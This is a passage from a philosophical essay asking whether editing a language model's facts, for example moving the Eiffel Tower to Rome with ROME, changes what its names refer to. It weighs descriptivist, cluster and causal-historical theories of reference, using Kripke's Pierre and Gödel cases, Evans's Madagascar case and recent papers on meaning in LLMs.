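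Hu and colleagues also illustrate a case where the same fact is given one new value in Chinese and another in English, and the model then answers differently in each language. Measurements of the model's internal states are consistent with the two edits being independent. The changes from the two edits were nearly perpendicular, and editing the same facts in both languages together produced almost exactly the sum of those changes.

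Other editing methods are better at carrying a new fact from one language to another. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) describes a test in which Carl Sagan's employer is changed to the BBC in English and the model is then asked in Spanish where he worked. It reports that edits of this kind can carry over. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) presents a method designed for cross-language editing, which beat the alternatives by a wide margin when tested in English and Chinese on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Whether a new fact carries over therefore depends partly on the editing method, so a failure doesn't by itself show that the model represents Sagan as a separate entity in each language.

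### From incompatible answers to two entities

The argument that an edit leaves a model with two towers goes like this:

1. After the edit, the model gives "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tower that Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair" incompatible attributes, since it places one in Rome and the other in Paris.
2. One entity cannot have incompatible attributes.
3. Therefore, the model represents two entities.

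Premise 1 holds for some edited models if the pattern persists across different wordings. The two answers must also refer to the same time, because a tower that someone has moved could have stood in both cities.

Premise 2 is true of towers, but the conclusion is about what a model represents, and a model could represent a tower as being in two cities even though no tower is. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nothing can represent one entity as having incompatible attributes. The tourist whose bad map puts one church on both sides of a river is a counterexample to that premise.

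A defender could rely on the weaker premise that a rational thinker who takes two expressions to refer to the same thing will not keep giving them incompatible attributes. This is plausible for careful people, but unedited models often fail to combine two facts that they can produce separately, so we can't assume that an edited model would detect the conflict and resolve it.

The phrase "represents two entities" is also unclear. It could mean that the model has two separate stores of information, one accessed through the name and the other through the description. It could mean that the two expressions denote different things. Or it could mean that the model treats them as denoting different things, as would a person who denied that they denote the same thing. A well-known example from the philosophy of language shows that one of these can be true while another is false.

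### Pierre and his two names for London

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, imagines Pierre, a Frenchman who has never left France. Pierre has heard of a famous city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to an unattractive part of London, where he learns English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to agree that "London is not pretty". He doesn't take back what he said in French, because he assumes Londres is a different city.

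Pierre believes that London is pretty if we go by his French, and that it isn't if we go by his English. Yet he may be an excellent logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction. Kripke offers no solution. His main thesis is that the puzzle is real, with the corollary that any account of belief has to deal with it. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* mentions a common reply, that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs.

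We can use Pierre's case here without solving the puzzle. He uses "Londres" as other French speakers do and "London" as his neighbours do, so both names denote London. This is true even though he associates incompatible attributes with the two names, keeps what he learned under each separate, and would deny that they name the same city. Showing that the expressions in an edited model denote two towers therefore requires evidence other than their incompatible attributes.

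The example doesn't depend on translation either, which matters because most edits involve only English. In a variant with one name, a man hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a statesman called Paderewski, and wrongly concludes they are two people.

In one sense, Pierre's beliefs still involve two cities. *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* (Lewis, 1981) describes a possible world that fits everything Pierre believes. In that world, Bristol has become beautiful and been renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French call it "Londres", while London has decayed into slums. Pierre would not be surprised if someone persuaded him that he lived in this world. Lewis concludes that Pierre's belief that London is pretty is about whatever plays one of the "London-roles" for him. London plays both roles in the actual world, but Bristol and London play one each in the imagined world.

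An edited model's answers might fit a world with two towers, one in Rome that people call "the Eiffel Tower" and one in Paris that Eiffel's company built for the fair. That would describe how the model's information fits together, but it would not mean that the name and the description refer to different towers in the actual world, which has only one.

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) treats Pierre's case as ordinary once we talk about belief tokens instead of belief types. A token is a particular belief in one person's head, while a type is a belief that many people can share. Pierre formed one token in France and another, unconnected token in England, and both are about London. On this view, an edited model could have two tokens about one tower.

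Among the editing experiments, the closest match to Pierre is the model that gives different answers in Chinese and English. It has two names for one subject, and a change made under one name has little effect under the other. Most other edits are less like his case, because Pierre never had the information that London is Londres. A model trained on thousands of sentences about Gustave Eiffel and the 1889 fair did have the information that the Eiffel Tower is the tower built for the fair, and may well still output it after the edit. If it does, and also places the Eiffel Tower and the tower built for the fair in different cities, it is more like someone who contradicts himself than like Pierre, who believes that London and Londres are two cities.

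Pierre also had contact with London in both languages, first by hearing about the city in French and then by living there. "Rome" is in the edited model because a researcher chose it, and no tower in Rome played any part. Nobody doubts that Pierre's words refer to something, but whether a model's words do is an open question. His case defeats an argument for two towers, but it gives no positive reason to think that the edited name still denotes the original tower.

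### A more direct test

Someone could find out whether Pierre thinks there are two cities by asking him whether London is Londres, and then telling him that it is. He would first say no, and then see that he had to give up one of his beliefs. Researchers could similarly ask an edited model whether the Eiffel Tower is the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair. They could then present the two locations together, one under the name and one under the description, and ask whether both can be right.

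The description must be one that the edit gives no reason to abandon. "Built for the 1889 fair" is suitable if, in the edit, someone moved the tower in 2025, but not if the tower was always in Rome. Before the edit, the model should answer the identity question correctly and reject false pairings, such as the claim that Tokyo Tower was built for the 1889 fair. Otherwise, a "yes" after the edit might only show that the model tends to agree.

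Memorized sentences are a bigger problem. Training text states many times that the Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 fair, so a model could repeat this without applying facts about one to the other. The prompt could instead give a new fact using only the description, such as "Workers painted the tower built for the 1889 fair green last week", and then ask what colour the Eiffel Tower is. The model can't have memorized that answer. As a control, the same prompt should not lead the model to answer "green" for Tokyo Tower.

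The question about conflict also needs a control, which is to give an unedited model of the same size both locations in its prompt and ask it the same question. A model that can't detect this kind of contradiction in general won't detect one that an edit created. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each pair of answers.

| Are they the same tower? | Can both locations be right? | Interpretation |
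|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model treats them as one tower and has conflicting information about it |
| No | Yes | The model treats them as two towers, as Pierre does with his two cities |
| Yes | Yes | The model missed the conflict, or supposes that the tower moved |
| No | No | The model may reject one of the locations for another reason, or its answers may be noise |

Even a reliable "no" to the identity question would not show that the name denotes a second tower, because Kripke's Pierre wrongly denies that London and Londres are the same city.

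RippleEdits has no query that directly poses the identity question. The closest evidence on the conflict question is a pair of scores that Cao and colleagues report for prompts that cast doubt on an edited fact or challenge it. On a scale from 0 to 1, ROME scored 0.36 and 0.07 with GPT-2 XL, and 0.03 and 0.41 with LLaMA 2 7B, while their own method, MEGA, scored at least 0.97 on all four. When a model stops answering "Rome" after a challenge, it may have detected a conflict with its older information, or the extra words may have weakened the effect of the edit. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, and they don't measure whether the model connects the name with a description.

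No published study appears to have run the full test. It would need little new data, since RippleEdits already pairs edited names with descriptions of the same entities, and the identity and conflict questions could be generated from those pairs.

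## The argument from descriptions that the edited representation denotes something else

Descriptivism offers a way to argue that an edited name has a new referent, even though contradictory answers don't show this. GPT-J learned about the Eiffel Tower from text alone, so all it has is a set of descriptions, such as being an iron tower in Paris that Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair. If a name denotes whatever fits enough of these descriptions, and edits keep replacing them, the name should eventually denote something else or nothing at all.

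The argument applies more strongly to a text-only model than to a person, because the model cannot see the tower. A Parisian who became convinced that the tower was in Rome could still see it from the window and call it by its name. Descriptivism is also a natural theory to try on language models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) draws on Frege and Russell to interpret how these models represent language.

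The argument assumes that the model's own descriptions determine what is denoted. Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, distinguishes theories on which each speaker's descriptions matter from theories, such as Strawson's, that pool the descriptions of a community. If the community's descriptions determine what "Eiffel Tower" denotes, then editing GPT-J doesn't change what the name denotes, because millions of people still describe the tower correctly. The argument therefore works best for the model's internal representation of the tower. It applies to the printed name only if the model counts as a speaker with its own descriptions.

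### How many descriptions are enough

The idea that enough, but not necessarily all, of the descriptions associated with a name must be true of its bearer is usually traced to Searle's "Proper Names" (1958). Searle suggests asking people who use the name "Aristotle" which facts about him they regard as essential and established. In the passages Zvolenszky quotes, Searle holds that someone who uses the name presupposes that "a sufficient but so far unspecified number" of the statements of these facts are true of one object.

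Searle required at least one of the descriptions associated with a name to be true of its bearer, but he deliberately left open how many. He thought names were useful because people can talk about Aristotle without first agreeing on which facts identify him, and he called names "pegs on which to hang descriptions".

The weights come from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970 in which he set out the cluster theory in order to attack it. In his version, a name refers to the object that satisfies most, or a weighted majority, of the speaker's beliefs about the name's bearer. If no unique object does, the name doesn't refer. Kripke compares the descriptions to members of a corporation, some of whom own more stock than others, while some have only non-voting stock.

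Zvolenszky argues that Searle never held the theory that Kripke attacked. In Searle's account, speakers normally presuppose the descriptions rather than assert them, so "Aristotle was wise" can be a claim about the man alone. But the presupposed descriptions still determine whom the name denotes, so an edit that changed enough of them could change the denotation.

### A vote on the Eiffel Tower

A small example makes the argument more precise. Give each description i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let tᵢ(y) be 1 if the description is true of an object y and 0 if it isn't. The object's score is

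S(y) = Σ wᵢ tᵢ(y).

The table gives invented weights to six descriptions of the Eiffel Tower. Each of the last three columns shows the weight that still favours the real tower after a further change to what the model associates with the name.

| Description before the edit | Weight | City changed | Site and fair follow | Builder changed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron lattice tower | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
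| Built by Eiffel's company | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| In Paris | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Built for the 1889 Paris fair | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| On the Champ de Mars | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 330 metres high | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score of the real tower | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If denotation requires more than half the weight, "Eiffel Tower" still denotes the real tower after the site and the fair have changed, but only just. With a threshold of 0.6, it no longer does. Even a score of 0.30 meets Searle's minimum, although he didn't claim that meeting it was enough.

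How far the score falls depends on how the tower is supposed to have come to be in its new location. If people were always mistaken about where it was, it can't have stood at the Paris fair, and the score is 0.55. If someone moved it last year, it was still built for that fair, and the score is 0.70. The builder is the same in both cases, so the score falls to 0.30 only with a second edit or accidental damage.

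The score doesn't matter if an edit only represents a hypothetical change of location. Kripke argues that names are rigid designators, meaning that they denote the same object even when we talk about situations in which that object has different properties. If we say that Hitler might have spent his life quietly in Linz, we are still talking about Hitler. This is true even for someone who first identified Hitler by his crimes.

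By the same reasoning, "Imagine that Rome would have been the location of the Eiffel Tower" is about the tower in Paris, no matter how many other facts change in the imagined case. The argument from descriptions works only if the edit changes what the model treats as actually true.

### Why complete ripples threaten reference more

In the example, the real tower scores 0.80 after an edit that fails to spread and 0.55 after one that spreads completely, because the complete edit also replaces the old site and fair, which are still true of the tower. On the cluster theory, then, the better an editing method is at changing related facts, the more it puts reference at risk. This is awkward for anyone who takes an edit's failure to spread as a sign that the model no longer refers to the tower.

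The result depends on the model keeping its old descriptions when the new ones fail to appear, but it often doesn't. Cohen and colleagues sampled failures after ROME edits to GPT-2 and found the old answer in only 27% of them. The rest were abstentions or noise. If neither the site nor the fair changes correctly, and each keeps its old value with probability 0.27, the real tower's expected score is 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.62. That is much closer to the score after a complete ripple than to 0.80.

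An edit to one fact that also damages unrelated facts could remove more of the real tower's descriptions than a careful edit that carries through all its consequences. After ROME edits, GPT-2 kept 37.6% of the unrelated facts that the benchmark tested. At that rate, the expected contribution of the tower's shape, builder and height falls from 0.55 to 0.21, and the total falls to about 0.27. This is a rough illustration, because a rate measured across many relations and entities may not hold for the shape of a famous tower, and a model that misses a fact with one prompt may produce it with another.

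A missing description counts against the real tower less than a false one. If the model gives no site, a descriptivist can leave the site out and divide by the weight that remains. With a false city, a false fair and no site, the real tower scores 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61, compared with 0.55 if the model names a wrong site. Kripke doubts that a lack of information matters at all. He points out that someone who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" still uses the name to refer to Feynman.

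Noise and a successful ripple also affect reference differently, even when they lower the tower's score by the same amount. The new answers in a successful ripple all describe one tower in Rome, so they could in principle fit some other object. Random wrong answers are unlikely to fit any single object, so a noisy edit is more likely to leave the name without a referent than to give it a new one.

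### Whether anything in Rome fits

Suppose an edited model describes the Eiffel Tower as an iron lattice tower, 330 metres high, that a Roman firm built for a fair in Rome. It also places the tower on the Campus Martius, the ancient field that the Champ de Mars is named after. With the same weights, the real tower scores 0.30, and the Colosseum scores 0.20 for being in Rome. An electricity pylon in Rome scores higher than both, at 0.45, if we count steel as iron.

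No object satisfies a majority of the descriptions, so if the name can only denote an object that does, it denotes nothing. A weaker rule would have the name denote whichever object fits the descriptions best. According to Kripke, Strawson required only a sufficient plurality. But many pylons in Rome fit the descriptions equally well, so the weaker rule doesn't pick out a single object either.

If there were exactly one lattice mast on the Campus Martius, it would score 0.55, and "Eiffel Tower" would denote it. A phone company could then change what the model's representation denotes by putting up a mast, without anyone changing the model or mentioning the mast to it. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

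An imagined tower is another possible referent, though an unlikely one. Some philosophers think that names can denote fictional things, such as Sherlock Holmes, but Holmes comes from an author's stories. The tower in Rome comes only from a triple that a researcher wrote to test an editing method, and the researcher wanted a false statement about the Eiffel Tower, not a new character. For a single edit like this one, cluster theory therefore leaves two likely answers, that the name still denotes the real tower or that it denotes nothing.

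### Who sets the weights

The weights in the example are arbitrary, and a descriptivist needs a principled way to choose them. Zvolenszky discusses the related objection that nobody has explained which descriptions belong in the cluster. Strawson relied on the facts that speakers mention most often and, according to Kripke, weighted them equally, so the most trivial facts count as much as the most important.

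With equal weights for the six descriptions, the real tower scores 0.83 after the city changes, 0.50 after the site and fair follow, and 0.33 after the builder changes. The complete ripple now leaves the tower with half the weight, which isn't a majority. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the descriptions, even if the tower and the model stay the same. Adding "in France" and "beside the Seine" makes eight descriptions. A complete ripple then leaves only three true, and the tower scores 0.38.

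Researchers could try to measure how much weight each descriptive detail carries in an unedited model. They could describe a tower with one detail changed, such as an iron lattice tower that Eiffel's company built in Lyon, and record how often the model still calls it the Eiffel Tower. The details that most affect the answer when changed would get the most weight. But this would measure how the model guesses a name from a description, and a detail can be a good clue to a name without determining what the name refers to.

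The edit might change the weights too. ROME makes "Rome" very probable after the tower's name, so the new city could become more prominent than the old one was. If the city's weight rose from 0.20 to 0.50 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the real tower's score would fall to 0.50 even if the edit changed no other descriptions.

The best reply is that a vague criterion can still have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. On the cluster theory, a tower is clearly still the referent if it fits nearly all the descriptions, and clearly not if it fits none. This answers the charge that the theory is useless, but it doesn't help the argument with a single edit, whose score lies between those extremes.

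### Counting descriptions that contradict each other

An edited model may place the tower in Rome with some prompts and in Paris with others. On classical descriptivism, if the description that fixes the name's reference includes both locations, the name refers to nothing, because no tower is in both cities. On cluster theory, the name can still refer, because its referent only has to fit enough of the associated descriptions.

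If the model answers Rome to 70% of prompts about the tower's city and Paris to the other 30%, a descriptivist could divide the city's weight in the same proportions. The real tower would then score 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.86. No object can score 1, because the two answers contradict each other, but one can still have the highest score.

However, the percentages depend on which prompts someone tries. It is also unclear which answers count as descriptions associated with the name. If the model gives Paris only when the prompt describes the tower without naming it, "in Paris" may not be one of the descriptions associated with "Eiffel Tower". Kripke states the theory in terms of what a speaker believes, and a model whose answer changes with the wording may not have a settled belief to count. In that case, the theory does not determine what the name denotes.

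### Descriptions that rely on other speakers

A descriptivist who wants the name to denote the same thing after an edit can add a different kind of description, "the thing that other people call the Eiffel Tower". The tower in Paris fits this description whatever the model prints about Rome. If the description has more than half the weight, the real tower wins every vote in the example. Causal descriptivism gives such a description all the weight, so a name denotes whatever fits something like "the thing at the start of the chain of uses from which I got this name".

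Kripke warns that descriptions of this kind can be circular. William Kneale had proposed that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". If this means the individual whom the speaker calls Socrates, it doesn't settle whom the name refers to, and Kripke compares it to deciding to use "Glunk" for the man one calls "Glunk". He accepts that someone could use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name, since that description doesn't depend on the speaker's own use of the name.

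The description "what people call the Eiffel Tower" avoids the circle in the same way, because which tower people mean by the name doesn't depend on GPT-J. But then people's use of the name determines what it denotes, and the description only takes its referent from that use. A descriptivist who relies on this description has accepted most of what the causal-historical theory claims.

A language model may not have this description in the relevant sense, either. Its training text contains sentences about what people call the tower, but a person who defers to other speakers does more than repeat such sentences. She gives up her own description when she learns that it doesn't fit what they are talking about. A model that keeps saying "Rome" after such a correction isn't deferring in this way.

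The requirement that descriptions not be circular is also a problem for the claim that a model has only descriptions. In Kripke's example, someone who identifies Cicero as the man who denounced Catiline needs a way to identify Catiline other than as the man Cicero denounced. Most descriptions of the Eiffel Tower also contain names, such as "Paris", "Eiffel" and "the Champ de Mars". If the model has only descriptions, it needs descriptions for "Paris" too, and one of them is likely to be "the city with the Eiffel Tower".

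This leaves the descriptivist with a dilemma. If nothing connects any of these names to the world, they may all fail to denote anything, and then an edit has no referent to take away. If "Paris" denotes Paris because of how people used it in the training text, "Eiffel Tower" can denote the tower for the same reason, even if the tower doesn't fit most of the descriptions the model associates with the name.

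One way to avoid the circle is to assign referents to all the names at once, choosing the assignment that makes as many of the model's sentences true as possible. But this requires a weight for every sentence, and weights were already hard to choose for six descriptions.

### Gödel and Schmidt

Even if the weights are agreed and the descriptions aren't circular, something may fit the descriptions without being the referent. Kripke notes that many people have heard only one thing about Gödel, that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. He imagines that a man called Schmidt proved the theorem, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the cluster theory, people who know only about the proof would then be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they would instead be referring to Gödel, with a false belief about him.

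Suppose, in a similar case, that researchers edit GPT-J until everything it outputs about "the Eiffel Tower" is true of Tokyo Tower, a 333-metre lattice tower that opened in 1958. Tokyo Tower now fits the descriptions perfectly, so on the cluster theory it is the referent. But someone who asked the model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and got the answer 1958, would say that the model was wrong about the Eiffel Tower rather than right about Tokyo Tower.

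A descriptivist could object that this judgement reflects the reader's use of the name, not the model's. People who say "Gödel" intend to refer to the man others call Gödel, and a model may have no such intention. The objection has some force because the Schmidt example is about human speakers.

But if the model has no part in the human practice of using the name, it is unclear why its descriptions should determine a referent. An ant trail that happened to spell out a perfect description of Tokyo Tower still wouldn't be about it. The descriptivist needs the model's connection to human language to be strong enough to give its descriptions meaning but too weak for its names to keep their usual referents. That may be a tenable position, but it needs a separate argument.

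The prophet Jonah is a closer match for an edited name whose descriptions fit nothing in particular. Kripke reports that biblical scholars think Jonah was a real person but that nearly everything in the Book of Jonah is legend. They accept only that he was a Hebrew prophet, which is true of many people. Almost no weighting of the book's descriptions would therefore pick him out, yet the scholars can still say of him that no fish swallowed him. A legend about a real prophet and a legend about nobody could contain the same descriptions, so the descriptions alone can't explain the difference between them.

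Zvolenszky considers the case of Jonah as an objection to Searle, who seems committed to saying that the rules of language guarantee that Jonah did at least one of the things attributed to him. She replies that no such guarantee follows if the descriptions are only presupposed and a sentence about Jonah is just about the man. This answers the point about the rules of language, but it doesn't explain how the name comes to denote Jonah when the presupposed descriptions don't single him out.

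### Reference as a profile

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also thinks that reference involves many descriptions, but he doesn't think a word refers to whatever fits most of them. He objects to treating reference as a single link between a word and an object. People refer to Paris through what he calls a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes that converge on one city. The profile lets people distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and correct someone who calls Paris the capital of Germany.

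On Rhee's account, language models don't have human profiles, because they don't perceive or remember anything as people do. But people's dealings with Paris leave patterns in language, and training turns these patterns into relations among a model's weights and internal states. He concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human practice.

Part of Rhee's evidence is a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model produce text related to the bridge. He also cites work on neurons that affect whether a model expresses a particular fact. These experiments are good evidence that the structures influence the output, but weaker evidence about what the structures denote, since a feature for an imaginary bridge could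 steer a model's text just as well.

Rhee doesn't discuss whether an edit changes what a name denotes, so we have to infer an answer from his account. Getting the city wrong probably wouldn't change the referent by itself. Someone who calls Paris the capital of Germany has made a mistake about Paris, and the profile includes the possibility of correcting such mistakes. By the same standard, a model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome has made a mistake about the Eiffel Tower.

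On his account, missing ripples also seem to count against reference, whereas on the cluster theory they help to preserve it. If the tower's name leads the model to Rome and "the tower built for the 1889 fair" leads it to Paris, then two routes that should converge on one thing no longer do.

If the edit rippled completely, the routes would still converge, but on a tower that doesn't exist, so convergence can't be all that matters. Rhee traces reference to people's dealings with the world, which in this case were with the tower in Paris. Nobody has ever photographed or climbed an Eiffel Tower in Rome. This favours the view that the edited profile is still a profile of the original tower, with a false location added.

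Rhee doesn't say how far the routes can diverge before a profile stops being about one thing. He can't require them to converge completely, because they don't in many unedited models either.

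## The argument from causal history that it still denotes the original

A causal-historical theorist would ask where the edited model got the name "Eiffel Tower", and would care much less about which descriptions now go with it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A name denotes the thing at the origin of the chain of uses that passed it on.
2. A model that learned from human text inherits the chains of the names in that text.
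3. An edit changes what the model outputs about the name's bearer and leaves the chain as it was.
4. Therefore, the edited model's "Eiffel Tower" still denotes the tower in Paris, and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a false statement about that tower.

Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt supports the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen's Peano example shows how little someone needs to know about a person to refer to them by name. Luke refers to Peano although his one belief about him fits Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen also suppose that both logicians went by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and only later got the names we use. Luke's text would still be about Peano, so he doesn't need to know what Peano's contemporaries called him.

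If a model learns from the sentence Luke read and then prints it, its use of "Peano" has much the same history as his. An edited model is in a similar position, except that the false sentence comes from a researcher who knows it is false.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops the claim about inheritance into a full Kripkean argument. He holds that many expressions in the output of current models refer to the same things as when people use them, because training sustains the reference the names already had. His claim is about the words, and he assumes the models have no mental states like ours. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Koch defends it in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025) against an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin.

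Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also apply causal theories to machines. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applications. They think existing causal theories are too closely tied to human speakers and propose versions that don't require the system to have beliefs or intentions.

### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept much of the causal theory but deny that models inherit reference in the way it describes. They point to Kripke's condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

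This intention doesn't have to be conscious. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of the Peano case, Lucy reads the name on a web page and forms a concept of Peano, and this concept then explains why she uses the name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", a second concept would explain those uses.

They argue that nothing in a language model could serve the same function. Training teaches a model only which token is likely to come next. The model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about an animal or about cricket. The network operates on numbers, and the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that it can encode that its tokens are words.

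The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that a model starts with. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that attention makes later vectors depend on the surrounding text, so a model can distinguish a tennis racket from a loud racket. Meng and colleagues found that states at the end of a subject's name strongly affect which facts the model gives. Such a state partly explains the output, as Lucy's concept explains hers. Having such a state falls short of intending to follow other speakers, but it makes it harder to claim that models have nothing of the right kind.

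Mandelkern and Linzen leave the matter open. They think a speaker may need a minimal, implicit intention, like a child's, to use a word as the community does, and they warn against asking more of models than of children. Koch argues that a model can form any intention that causal theories require.

Stone and Stojnić go further and deny that even people need a matching intention to produce a word. A speaker who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and has still produced the word "bat". In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test. It would be strange to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

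These cases show that an utterance can mean something the speaker didn't intend on that occasion. But the doctor is a competent speaker who generally intends to use English words as other people do, so the cases don't quite show that a system with no intentions can produce a meaningful utterance.

The dispute matters less for edits than it seems, though, because the objection doesn't support the verdict that an edit gave the name a new referent. If borrowing takes an intention and models have none, then "Eiffel Tower" denoted nothing in GPT-J's output even before the edit, so the edit had no reference to break. A model without intentions also can't give an old name to a new thing, as the aardvark's owner does, because that takes a decision.

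### Copies with a changed word

Photocopiers have no intentions, yet a photocopied page is about whatever the original was about. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of the book. If a page fell out and a faulty copier duplicated it by accident, the word on the duplicate would still refer to him, because a causal link to the biographer's own word is enough for reference.

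Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about photocopies, but only because a copier preserves the meaning of what goes in. If someone copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand and made bad enough mistakes, the copy would no longer have the meaning she gave the book. This looks like a special problem for an edited model, since an edit is meant to change the content.

Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces any name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful and about Obama. The name gets its reference from earlier uses of "Barack Obama", and the sentence gets its structure from the input. An edit replaces the city and keeps the name, so "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should be meaningful for the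 same reason.

For whole sentences, Lederman and Mahowald also require that the model be causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, so that it prints sensible sentences if trained on sensible text and gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model would end up with the same weights if its training text came from speakers of a language that looked just like English but had very different meanings. In that case the sentences would mean something else, but the community would still understand the training text, and presumably the output too, so the example doesn't clearly refute the condition.

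Under this condition, if editing damages a model so badly that it prints mostly gibberish, its sentences no longer have derivative meaning, though individual names in them might still refer. But a model can miss every consequence of an edit and still write intelligible English.

How editing experiments work also supports the claim that the causal chain stays intact. In most of them, a person types the name. When a researcher prompts GPT-J to complete a sentence about what the Eiffel Tower is right across from, and it adds the Vatican, the name denotes whatever the researcher uses it to denote. Sometimes the edited model produces the name itself, as when it completed a sentence about the famous tower in Paris. ROME should have little effect before the name appears, so the model probably produced the name from what it had learned in training.

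### Madagascar and the source of information

A name's reference can change even when the chain of uses is unbroken. Gareth Evans gave the example of Madagascar in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973). The name originally denoted part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island. He intended to use the name as his informants did, and a chain of uses leads from them to us, yet it now denotes the island. So the first premise of the argument is false as it stands, and intending to defer to earlier speakers does not guarantee that the reference stays the same.

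Evans proposed that a body of information is about its dominant source, the thing that had the largest causal role in producing the information, whether or not the information is true. Almost everything people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from dealings with the island.

Cappelen and Dever adapt the idea to machines. On their view, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a name goes with a file of information, and a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training.

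On this view, editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not change which tower the model's information is about. That information comes from thousands of sentences by people who saw the tower, measured it or read about it. The edit adds one item, and no tower in Rome had any part in producing it.

Dominant source also differs from best fit when edits accumulate. RippleEdits gives Bill Gates a false spouse, taken from a record of some other person's marriage. That person is the source of only one of the model's many items of information about Gates, and the next false edit would usually add an item from someone else. A long series of random edits could make most of the model's information about Gates false without making any one other person its dominant source.

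The result is different if researchers replace every fact under the name "Eiffel Tower" with the corresponding fact from an encyclopedia entry on Tokyo Tower. Nearly all of the information then comes from Tokyo Tower, through the people who wrote that entry. But if a random generator happened to produce the same facts, Tokyo Tower would have played no part in producing them. The table compares three ways of assigning a referent.

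| Edit under "Eiffel Tower" | Best fit with the descriptions | Dominant source of the information | Origin of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| City changed to Rome | Tower in Paris | Tower in Paris | Tower in Paris |
| Every fact replaced from an entry on Tokyo Tower | Tokyo Tower | Tokyo Tower | Tower in Paris |
| Every fact replaced at random, matching Tokyo Tower by luck | Tokyo Tower | None | Tower in Paris |
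| Every fact replaced, each from a different building | Probably none | None | Tower in Paris |

Even if researchers copy the entry on Tokyo Tower, the name "Eiffel Tower" in the model's output probably still denotes the tower in Paris. "Madagascar" changed its reference because a whole community came to use it for the island, but here only one model's information has changed, and English speakers still use "Eiffel Tower" as they did before. The model's stored information could be about Tokyo Tower even though the name in its output denotes the tower in Paris.

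Stone and Stojnić hold that when a word appears to change its meaning, someone has tacitly coined a new word with the same form. The mainland and the island would then have two names that sound alike. On this approach, we would have to ask whether the person who edited the model coined a second name "Eiffel Tower".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the dominant-source principle using the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. They think a model encodes all of these people with one vector. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good reason to work out the source for each use of a name in context, rather than once for each spelling. The objection matters less for "Eiffel Tower", which nearly always refers to the same tower in the training text.

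Their second objection is that effects don't generally represent their causes. A footprint has a foot as its dominant source, and smoke has a fire, but neither contains a false statement about its source. An internal state therefore needs something more than a causal source to be a representation.

### Whether the editor's intention matters

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, make the same change to separate copies of GPT-J. Ana wants her copy to output a falsehood about the tower in Paris. Ben has opened a restaurant in Rome called the Eiffel Tower and wants his copy to give its location. The edited models have identical weights, and both print "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." It is hard to believe that the output of Ana's model is a false claim about the tower while the output of Ben's is a true claim about the restaurant.

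Lederman and Mahowald use a similar intuition to argue against the idea that a model's words get their meaning from its creators' intentions. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's output meant anything.

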